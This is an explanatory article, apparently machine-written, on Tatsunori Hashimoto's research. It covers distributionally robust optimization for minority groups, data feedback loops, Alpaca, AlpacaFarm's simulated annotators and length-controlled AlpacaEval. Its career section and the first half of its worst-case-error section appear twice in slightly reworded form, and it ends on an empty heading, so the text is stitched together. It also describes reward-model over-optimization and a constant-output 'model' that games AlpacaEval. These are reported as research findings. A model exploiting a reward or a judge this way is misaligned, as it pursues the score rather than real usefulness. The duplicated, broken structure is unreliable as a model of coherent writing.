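# Tatsunori Hashimoto's research on robustness, simulated human feedback, language model opinions, watermarks and liability

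## Career and the problem of worst-case error, 2016–2022

Tatsunori Hashimoto is a computer scientist at Stanford University who uses statistics to study how machine learning systems fail and which people are affected. Much of his work concerns language models, programs that write text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing from them. He helped create Alpaca, a low-cost 2023 imitation of a commercial chatbot model, and OpinionQA, a test of whose opinions language models express.

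Hashimoto studied statistics and mathematics at Harvard and finished a PhD at MIT in 2016 under Tommi Jaakkola and David Gifford. According to *Tatsu Hashimoto*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, he then worked with John Duchi and Percy Liang as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, studying the tradeoff between average and worst-case performance. A 2019 paper lists his affiliation as Microsoft, and he is now an assistant professor at Stanford. He and Liang teach CS336, where students build a language model from scratch. The schedule on Stanford's *Course Staff* page lists him as the lecturer for eight of the 19 lectures in spring 2026, including one on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

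On his profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, Hashimoto says he aims to use "robustness and worst-case performance as a lens" on basic problems in machine learning. His interest in AI risk is easiest to see in his funded projects. Schmidt Sciences supports his work on metrics meant to catch unsafe AI capabilities as they emerge, and Amazon Science's page on him lists a 2023 award for a framework for "language model safety research". These project descriptions don't cover how large he thinks the danger is or what he would have governments do about it.

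The focus on worst-case error came from the fact that a low average can hide large errors for a small group. A model's loss on an example measures how wrong it was, and its risk is the average loss over a population or a group. Developers ordinarily train a model to minimize the average loss on the training data. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 5 percent of words wrong for nine-tenths of its users and 30 percent wrong for the rest, who speak with a minority accent. Its overall error is 7.5 percent, which looks respectable, and training to minimize the average gives little weight to the smaller group's errors.

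### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to that minority over time. People who get bad service tend to quit and stop supplying data, so the next version of the model is fitted even less to them, and more of them quit. In the paper's model of this process, the expected number of users from a group in each round equals last round's number times the fraction who stay, plus new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the group's risk rises. The developer then retrains on whoever is left.

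A system that starts out fair may not stay fair, and the paper's smallest example shows why. Two equally large groups sit at the points −1 and +1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their own point. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both groups have a risk of exactly 1. The example assumes that the fraction of users who stay is e^(−risk), about 37 percent here, and that enough newcomers join to keep the size of both groups steady.

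If chance pushes the left group 1 percent above its usual size and the right group 1 percent below, the mean moves to −0.01. The left group's loss drops to about 0.98, its retention rises by about 2 percent, and after one more round it is about 1.1 percent above its usual size. The gap has grown by a tenth, and it keeps growing. Under the paper's general condition, the fair point for equal groups with equal risks is unstable if a measure of how strongly a shift in group sizes changes the groups' risks exceeds a threshold set by how users respond to risk. In this example the measure is 4 and the threshold is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the fair point is unstable under this condition too.

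The only other equilibria are those where the model returns the mean of one group and does not serve the other. The problem is worse if loss is plain distance instead of squared distance, because the best single number then moves to the larger group as soon as the groups differ in size, whatever the pattern of user loyalty. Either system would have passed an audit at launch.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

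The developer of a keyboard or a speech recognizer usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, so they can't use the obvious fix of measuring each group's risk and training for the worst one. Hashimoto attributes this missing information to cost and privacy in *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, a summary of this line of work on his website. The 2018 paper therefore assumes only a lower limit α on the share of the smallest group worth protecting.

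Its method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), trains a model to minimize the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence. For a distribution Q and the population P, this is the average over P of (q/p − 1)², where q and p are the densities of Q and P. The chi-squared ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r.

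If the ball is wide enough to contain the minority's own distribution, the worst-case risk over the ball is at least as high as the minority's risk, so reducing the worst case lowers the upper bound on the minority's risk. A radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough, where α is the minority's share of the population and is at most one half. Because the population is a mixture that includes the minority, the minority's density is everywhere at most 1/α times the population's. The ratio of the two densities minus 1 is therefore at most 1/α − 1, and because α is at most one half, its square is at most (1/α − 1)². The distance between the two distributions is the average of this square, so it is also at most (1/α − 1)².

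For a group that makes up a fifth of users, the ratio is at most 5 and the radius is 16, which is larger than necessary. Even a group that shares nothing with everyone else lies only 1/α − 1 = 4 away, because the ratio of 5 holds for just a fifth of the population. A wider ball still gives a valid guarantee, but it includes more distributions that match no real group.

Nobody could search through all those distributions one by one. Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent form, known as the dual, in which the worst-case risk is the smallest value over all thresholds η of

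C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η

The subscript plus means negative values count as zero, and C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), about 5.7 when α is 0.2. The formula ignores every loss below the threshold η and squares the excess above it. If η is 1, users with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 add nothing, a user with a loss of 2 adds 1, and a user with a loss of 4 adds 9. In practice, a developer can treat η as a setting to tune and train a neural network almost as before, without using group labels at any point.

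Hashimoto and his coauthors also proved that if the worst-case risk stays low enough in each round, the minority's share never falls below α, so the protection carries over to the next round. They acknowledged that this condition is hard to check in a real system. In a simulation with two clusters of users, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs with ordinary training, while DRO kept it at 0.8.

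Their test with people used text autocomplete. The team took 366,361 tweets, sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English, and trained simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They varied the share of African-American English from 10 to 90 percent and trained every mixture both ways, which made ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then used one of the systems to help them retype ten tweets in one of the dialects. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such suggestions for their own writing.

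Hashimoto and his coauthors used feedback from 1,000 users to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mixture, then fed those estimates into their rule for how groups grow and shrink. With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect was 4.0 instead of 3.7, and retention was 0.85 instead of 0.7, with a slight loss for the majority. This is decent evidence that the training method changes how useful the suggestions feel, but much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the study measured responses once and simulated everything after that. A live experiment would have cost too much. The workers also stood in for speakers of a dialect they may not have spoken. Their comments suggest they liked the system because it could complete slang, a benefit the training loss did not directly measure.

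Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose if a group with low average loss has a few members with very high losses, because the method then concentrates on those members. Hu and colleagues had made a similar point in 2018. They observed that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case distribution consists only of misclassified examples, which need not form a group in any ordinary sense. Hashimoto and colleagues replied that the bound remains valid even then, and that it is nearly exact in some cases, including their median example. I think this is a fair defense of the theorem but only a partial defense of the method, whose worth depends on which case a developer faces.

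## Career and the problem of worst-case error, 2016–2022

Tatsunori Hashimoto is a computer scientist at Stanford University who uses statistics to study how and for whom machine learning systems fail. Much of his work concerns language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and write text by choosing among those tokens. He helped create Alpaca, a cheap 2023 imitation of a commercial chatbot model, and OpinionQA, a test of whose opinions language models express.

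Hashimoto studied statistics and mathematics at Harvard and finished a PhD at MIT in 2016 under Tommi Jaakkola and David Gifford. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, he worked with John Duchi and Percy Liang on the tradeoff between average and worst-case performance, according to *Tatsu Hashimoto*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders. He gave Microsoft as his affiliation on a 2019 paper and is now an assistant professor at Stanford. He and Liang teach CS336, a course in which students build a language model from scratch. The schedule on Stanford's *Course Staff* page lists him for eight of the 19 lectures in spring 2026, including one on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

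In his profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, Hashimoto describes his aim as using "robustness and worst-case performance as a lens" on basic problems in machine learning. His interest in AI risk is clearest in his funded projects. Schmidt Sciences supports his work on metrics meant to catch unsafe capabilities in AI systems as they emerge, and Amazon Science's page *Tatsunori Hashimoto* lists a 2023 award for a framework for "language model safety research". These project descriptions don't show how large he thinks the danger is or what he would have governments do about it.

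Research on worst-case error starts from the fact that a good average can hide poor performance for a minority. A model's loss on an example measures how wrong it was, and its risk is its average loss over a population or group. Developers ordinarily train a model to minimize its average loss on the training data. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 5 percent of words wrong for nine-tenths of its users and 30 percent wrong for the rest, who speak with a minority accent. Its overall error is 7.5 percent, which looks respectable, and reducing the minority's error rate does little to lower the average.

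### Users who leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied what happens over time to a minority that a model serves badly. People who get bad service tend to quit. They then supply no more data, so the next version of the model fits their group even less well, and more of them quit. Hashimoto and his colleagues described this process in rounds. In each round, the expected number of users from a group equals the previous round's number multiplied by the fraction who stay, plus new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the group's risk rises. The developer then retrains the model on whoever is left.

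The paper's smallest example shows why a system that starts out fair may not stay fair. Two equally large groups of users sit at the points −1 and +1. The model picks a single number θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their own point. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both groups have a risk of 1. The fraction of users who stay is assumed to be e^(−risk), about 37 percent here, and enough newcomers arrive to hold both groups steady.

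Suppose chance makes the left group 1 percent larger than usual and the right group 1 percent smaller. The mean moves to −0.01. The left group's loss drops to about 0.98, its retention rises by about 2 percent, and after one more round the group is about 1.1 percent larger than usual. The gap has grown by a tenth, and it keeps growing. This agrees with the paper's general condition. For equal groups with equal risks, the fair point is unstable if a measure of how strongly a shift in group sizes changes the groups' risks exceeds a threshold set by how users respond to risk. In this example the measure is 4 and the threshold is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4.

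At the only other equilibria, the model returns the mean of one group and ignores the other. The problem is worse if loss is plain distance instead of squared distance, because the best single number jumps to the larger group as soon as one group outnumbers the other, whatever the pattern of user loyalty. An audit at launch would not have caught the problem in either system.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

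The obvious fix, measuring each group's risk and training for the worst one, requires knowing who belongs to which group. The developer of a keyboard or a speech recognizer usually doesn't know this. Hashimoto attributes the missing information to cost and privacy in *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, a summary of this line of work on his website. The 2018 paper therefore assumes only a lower limit α on the share of the smallest group worth protecting.

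Its method is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to minimize the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. The distance of a distribution Q from the population P is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average over P of (q/p − 1)², where q and p are the densities of Q and P. The chi-squared ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r.

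If the ball is wide enough to contain the minority's own distribution, the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the minority's risk, so reducing the worst case lowers that bound. A radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough, where α is the minority's share of the population and is at most one half. Because the population is a mixture that includes the group, its density is everywhere at least α times the group's, so the ratio of the group's density to the population's is at most 1/α. The ratio minus 1 is then at most 1/α − 1, and because α is at most one half, its square is at most (1/α − 1)². The distance that defines the ball is the average of this square over the population, so it is also at most (1/α − 1)².

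For a group that makes up a fifth of users, the ratio is at most 5 and the radius is 16, which is larger than necessary. Even a group that shares nothing with everyone else lies only 1/α − 1 = 4 away, because the ratio of 5 holds for just a fifth of the population. A wider ball still gives a valid guarantee, but it includes more distributions that match no real group.

Nobody could search through all those distributions one by one. Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent form, the dual, in which the worst-case risk is the smallest value over all thresholds η of

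C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, so the formula squares only the part of each loss above the threshold η. With η at 1, users with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 add nothing to the average, a user with a loss of 2 adds 1, and a user with a loss of 4 adds 9. The constant C is √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), or about 5.7 when α is 0.2. In practice a developer can treat η as a setting to tune and train a neural network almost as before, without group labels.

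Hashimoto and his coauthors also proved that if the worst-case risk stays low enough in each round, the minority's share stays above α, so the protection carries over to the next round. They conceded that this condition is hard to check in a real system. In a simulation with two clusters of users, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ordinary training, while DRO kept it at 0.8.

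Their test with people used text autocomplete. The team took 366,361 tweets in two estimated dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English, and trained simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They applied both training methods to five mixtures, ranging from 10 to 90 percent African-American English, which made ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one system. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use such suggestions for their own writing.

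Hashimoto and his coauthors used feedback from 1,000 users to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the mixture, then fed those estimates into their rule for how groups grow and shrink. With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect was 4.0 instead of 3.7, and retention was 0.85 instead of 0.7, with a slight loss for the majority. This is decent evidence that the training method changes how useful the suggestions feel, but much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the study measured responses once and simulated the rest. A live experiment would have been too expensive. The workers also stood in for speakers of a dialect they may not have spoken. Their comments suggest they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

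Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee is loose if a group with low average loss has a few members with very high losses, because the training then concentrates on those members. Hu and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2018. They observed that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case distribution consists entirely of misclassified examples, which need not form a group in any ordinary sense. Hashimoto and colleagues replied that the bound remains valid even then, and that it is nearly exact in some cases, including their own median example. This reply defends the theorem better than the method, because the method's usefulness depends on how tight the bound is in the case a developer faces.

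Outliers are a more practical worry. Classical robust statistics discards points that fit badly as likely errors, but DRO gives them extra weight on the assumption that they represent people the model serves poorly. Someone who plants garbage in the data can therefore make it look like a neglected minority. Hashimoto and his co-authors also warned against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. It protects whichever group has high losses, which may not be the group with a history of discrimination.

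Hashimoto and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society maximizes the welfare of its worst-off group. They apply his principle to the distribution of accuracy and acknowledge that their approach inherits the objections to it, which they leave to others to debate. Critics have said that Rawls's rule is absurdly averse to risk, that "the worst-off group" is an abstraction rather than an actual community, and that a utilitarian who gives each additional benefit less weight already has reason to favor the badly off.

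### Known groups, and two ways to fail them

If the developer knows the groups, the method can be much less pessimistic. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) abandoned the wide ball of distributions because it can lead a model to prepare for implausible ones. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the highest average loss of any group. During training, each group has a weight that rises with its loss and determines how much its examples count.

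They tried it on tasks where a network can take a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a network can score well on average by using the background. In CelebA, the network classifies hair color in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

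Group DRO did little at first because a large network can memorize its training set. Once the loss is near zero on every example, it is near zero for the worst group too, which leaves nothing to rebalance. The network's poor performance on that group shows up only on new data. Regularization fixed the problem. The term covers any restraint that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly, such as a heavy penalty on large parameters or an early end to training.

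| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Stopping early made ordinary training far less accurate on the rarest groups in the two image tasks. A network that can't fit every example will get some wrong, and minimizing average error tends to put those errors in the small groups. Group DRO changes where the errors fall, but lowers average accuracy by one to three points. Sagawa and colleagues came close to its results on the image tasks with a simpler method, drawing training examples equally often from every group. After tuning, this method reached 88.0 percent on Waterbirds, against 91.4 for group DRO, but on MultiNLI it did worse than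 ordinary training.

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, on the assumption that the model serves them poorly. *CTC-DRO* (2025), by Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues including Hashimoto, showed that this assumption can be badly wrong in speech recognition across several languages. The standard loss there, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probability of every way of lining up a transcript with the audio, and it tends to grow with the length of the recording. Spanish had high losses because many of its clips in their data were long, so group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the languages the models recognized best.

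In a comparison of the methods across 14 settings, each with six languages, group DRO increased the error of the worst-served language in seven settings and the average error in all 14. This is partly because a group whose loss is always highest gains weight every round until it has nearly all the weight, whether or not more training can help.

Their fix, CTC-DRO, compares batches with about the same total length of audio and damps the growth of weights that are already large. For three groups with losses of 3, 2 and 1, the optimum of the original objective puts all the weight on the first group. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, the damped objective gives them weights of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 settings. Its largest improvement cut the share of wrong characters in Cantonese from 97.2 to 51.4 percent, and its smallest cut the share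 in Khmer from 33.2 to 32.2 percent. A transcript with half its characters wrong is still of little use, and Bartelds and colleagues acknowledge that the disparities shrink but remain. CTC-DRO also needs group labels, which the method in the 2018 paper was designed to do without.

### Models that learn from their own labels

Users can damage the training data by leaving, as in the 2018 loop, or by staying and letting the model do their work. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagined a program that tags photographs. Some users accept its tags and post them online, and the developer later collects those posts to train the next version.

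Whether this makes a bias worse depends on how the model chooses an answer when it is uncertain. Suppose a set of photographs shows women in hospital clothes, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing to tell them apart. A model that always gives its best guess labels every woman a nurse, and those labels go into the next dataset. A model that samples, answering "nurse" two times in three, mislabels more pictures but keeps the proportions the same.

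Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a bound. Suppose each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels, and let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data. Then the bias can drift from its original level by at most δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds go by. If half the new labels come from the model, the limit is 2δ, and if four-fifths do, it is 5δ. Without any new human labels, the bound sets no limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that the model doesn't affect which pictures people take, only how they are labeled.

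Experiments broadly supported the theory. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds in which the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels. Bias grew more in a task with known gender bias. For activities where 70 percent of the people in the data were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90 percent of the time, and this rose to 97 percent after 16 rounds. The initial δ in this task was so large that the bound gave no guarantee.

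For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a small language model from 2019, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. With a method close to random sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per passage over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the predicted limit; they had no guarantee that δ would stay small for such a model. Training the model until it nearly memorized its data cut the final count with beam search to 0.8, but raised the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next words, from 32 to 599.

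## Alpaca and simulated human feedback, 2023–2025

By early 2023 several companies had chatbots that followed instructions well, but academics had no comparable model that they could inspect. That March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023) described how to make one for less than $600. The team, which included Hashimoto, started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style, which yielded 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100.

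Five of Alpaca's authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test consisted largely of everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, so the near-tie is better evidence that Alpaca had learned text-davinci-003's style than that it knew as much. Alpaca incorrectly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974.

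Nobody could use Alpaca commercially because LLaMA's license forbade it, OpenAI's terms barred people from using its models to develop competitors, and the team hadn't designed adequate safety measures. The team ran a public demo, then took it down, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. They had also considered that the recipe might help people build harmful models, but decided that the benefit to research was larger. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model* hoped that machine-written training data would not "drift away from humanity". Taori and Hashimoto had analyzed feedback loops, a similar problem, the year before.

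The same recipe worked for reasoning two years later. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and kept 1,000 hard and varied ones. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. To make the model reason for longer, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest for high-school students, fine-tuning raised the score from 26.7 to 50 percent, and the "Wait" trick raised it to 56.7 percent, a gain of two problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6 percent. On PhD-level science questions, the model scored 59.6 percent, well below o1-preview's 73.3. An automatic grader marked only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 training solutions correct, so the examples probably taught the model to reason at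 length more than they taught it mathematics. A follow-up, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

### How a model learns from comparisons

Alpaca was trained only by imitation, whereas OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a learned model of human preference scores highly. Few outside researchers could study RLHF, partly because paying people for feedback is expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), again including Hashimoto, paid crowdworkers $3,000 to judge one training set and $242 for each model they evaluated. They built a simulator in which researchers could try out methods for a fraction of that.

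RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, the method used to train Alpaca, in this case using 10,000 examples. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and a person provides pairwise feedback by picking the better response.

The next step turns the choices into a score. A copy of the fine-tuned model learns to give every response a number, its reward, such that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

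e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95 percent.

Developers can use this reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling they leave the language model alone, draw n responses to each instruction and return the one with the highest reward. Dubois and colleagues mostly set n to 1,024, which means generating 1,024 responses for every one a user sees. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model itself. The model writes responses to new instructions, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to increase

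reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the response. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the current model gives each of them 1.65 times its original probability. The logarithm is then about 50. With β at 0.02, the value that the team used with human feedback, the penalty is 1, which cancels a lead big enough to win 73 percent of comparisons.

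### Thirteen simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. A single GPT-4 prompt initially seemed sufficient because it agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a fourth crowdworker.

GPT-4's judgments were more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues compared single judgments with the majority of three others from the same source. Human judgments differed from the majority 35 percent of the time, while judgments from the GPT-4 prompt differed about 10 percent of the time.

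This matters because of over-optimization. A reward model fitted to a few thousand noisy choices picks up chance patterns in the data along with real preferences. Training the language model to earn higher rewards improves its responses at first, but eventually the extra reward comes mostly from exploiting the chance patterns, and the responses get worse while the reward keeps rising. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human feedback, the win rate (the share of instructions on which judges prefer a model's response to a reference model's) rose and then fell. When they used feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt, it never fell. A researcher who trusted that prompt would have trained for too long and concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling is much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

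So the team made the simulator less consistent. They used 13 simulated annotators, five built on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003, with different prompts and examples. For training, they also flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. This has the same effect as replacing half the labels with coin tosses, so they only had to pay for the other half. That cut the price of 1,000 comparisons from $12 to $6, compared with about $300 for human annotators. The simulator's labels now differed from its majority label 43 percent of the time, and over-optimization appeared.

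This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the rate of label flipping to reproduce over-optimization. They tried flipping 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of the labels, and 25 percent was the lowest rate that produced the effect. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm that the simulator behaves like people. The effect also depended mostly on the flips, since the 13 annotators showed no downturn without them. And random flips are a crude model of disagreement. If a fifth of users reliably prefer short answers, the simulator can represent them only as noise, and a reward model fitted to the pooled choices will mostly ignore them, much as average-loss training ignores a small group of speakers.

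### What the validation covers

Dubois and colleagues mainly tested whether the same methods performed best in simulation and with human feedback. They trained and evaluated each method in simulation, then repeated the process with human feedback for most of them. The reference model was text-davinci-003.

| Win rate (%) | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
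| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |

PPO raised the human win rate from 44 to 55 percent. The simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. But that figure includes models that the team hadn't trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which are easy to tell apart. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, based on the six models in the table. The simulator ranked these in the same order as humans did, except for one swapped pair of neighbors. Only four of the six had learned from comparisons. This is encouraging for using the simulator to choose between broad families of methods, but it provides little evidence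 about whether the simulator could separate two close variants of PPO.

The team also screened the crowdworkers, hiring those who agreed with the authors on more than 70 percent of a set of test questions and later dropping one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. The exclusion is reasonable, because someone answering at random would agree about as often, but it makes the remaining workers a little more like the model meant to imitate them.

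All the trained models started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were simple, single requests. Even under these conditions, some settings didn't carry over from simulation to human feedback. The best β in simulation was 0.002, a tenth of the value for human feedback. The simulator also relies on a judge much stronger than the model being trained, which a company working on the strongest model doesn't have.

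The simulator was also not a good way to produce finished models. When people judged the PPO model trained on its noisy feedback, the win rate was 43 percent, slightly below the starting point. Training on feedback from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt gave 50 percent. Researchers need the noise to predict how a method will behave with human feedback, but developers should leave it out if they just want a better model.

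### Correcting for long answers

PPO and best-of-n sampling both made responses longer. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. People in the AlpacaFarm study preferred the longer of two responses 62 percent of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64 percent of the time, so the team saw no reason to correct for length. Hashimoto and his colleagues then turned their evaluation into AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, which gave developers a reason to care about their scores. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Prompting a model to give as much detail as possible could move it well up the rankings.

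In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up terms for the quality of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then converts the sum into a probability. The length term flattens out because going from long to extremely long has little further effect on the judge. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

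If the quality and difficulty terms for an instruction add up to −0.5 and the length term is 0.7, the sum is 0.2 and the predicted chance of winning is 55 percent. Without the length term, it is 38 percent.

| Win rate (%) when the model is asked to be | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original score | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
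| Claude 2.1, original score | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from verbosity but left Claude 2.1 with a sizable one. Across 38 models, it also raised the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Some long answers are better because they contain more of what the user needed, and the regression can't distinguish this useful content from padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

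Length was only one way to game the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that returns the same irrelevant text for every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified real model at the time.

The human ranking also had problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents how a few companies tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, 27 in one case, and could publish only the best result. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would overstate the model's quality. This is the same over-optimization that happens with a reward model, except that the companies are selecting for a leaderboard score.

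Researchers still used AlpacaEval in 2026, especially to compare training methods on small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the regression to translations. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) includes a warning that the 0.98 correlation holds only for the default judge and reference model, which many studies change.

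*LSC-DPO* (2026) gives a more serious reason for caution. It used Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark, with newer judges to retest models that an earlier team had trained on preferences. Every model scored lower than the one it was trained from, although all of them had improved on AlpacaEval. Either benchmark could be at fault. Until someone finds out which, a gain on AlpacaEval alone is weak evidence that a training method works.

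### How far judges can replace people

AlpacaFarm's agreement figures, 65 percent against 66, came from 2023 models and one kind of task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found a similar match with newer models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and three doctoral students sort them by the same written rules. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree among themselves on the texts that divided the students. These conditions favored the models, because the three students were the paper's authors and each judgment was a yes or no under a codebook.

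Results vary more across a wider range of tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, start with items that at least three people have labeled, replace one person's label with a model's, and measure how much agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 35 percent, and in 47 percent when each used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model that does well on one dataset should still be tested on others.

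Passing the test also shows only that the model preserves what the annotators have in common. Omar and colleagues point out that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires group labels. Matching the spread of human answers is harder still. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes a gap much like the one in AlpacaFarm, in which models reproduce people's labels better than their uncertainty.

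Some human labels are therefore still necessary, at least to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes one such correction. It works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new data as on the labeled sample, and a difference in response length could break that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the corrected score is sometimes less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

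### Safety training and simulated tools

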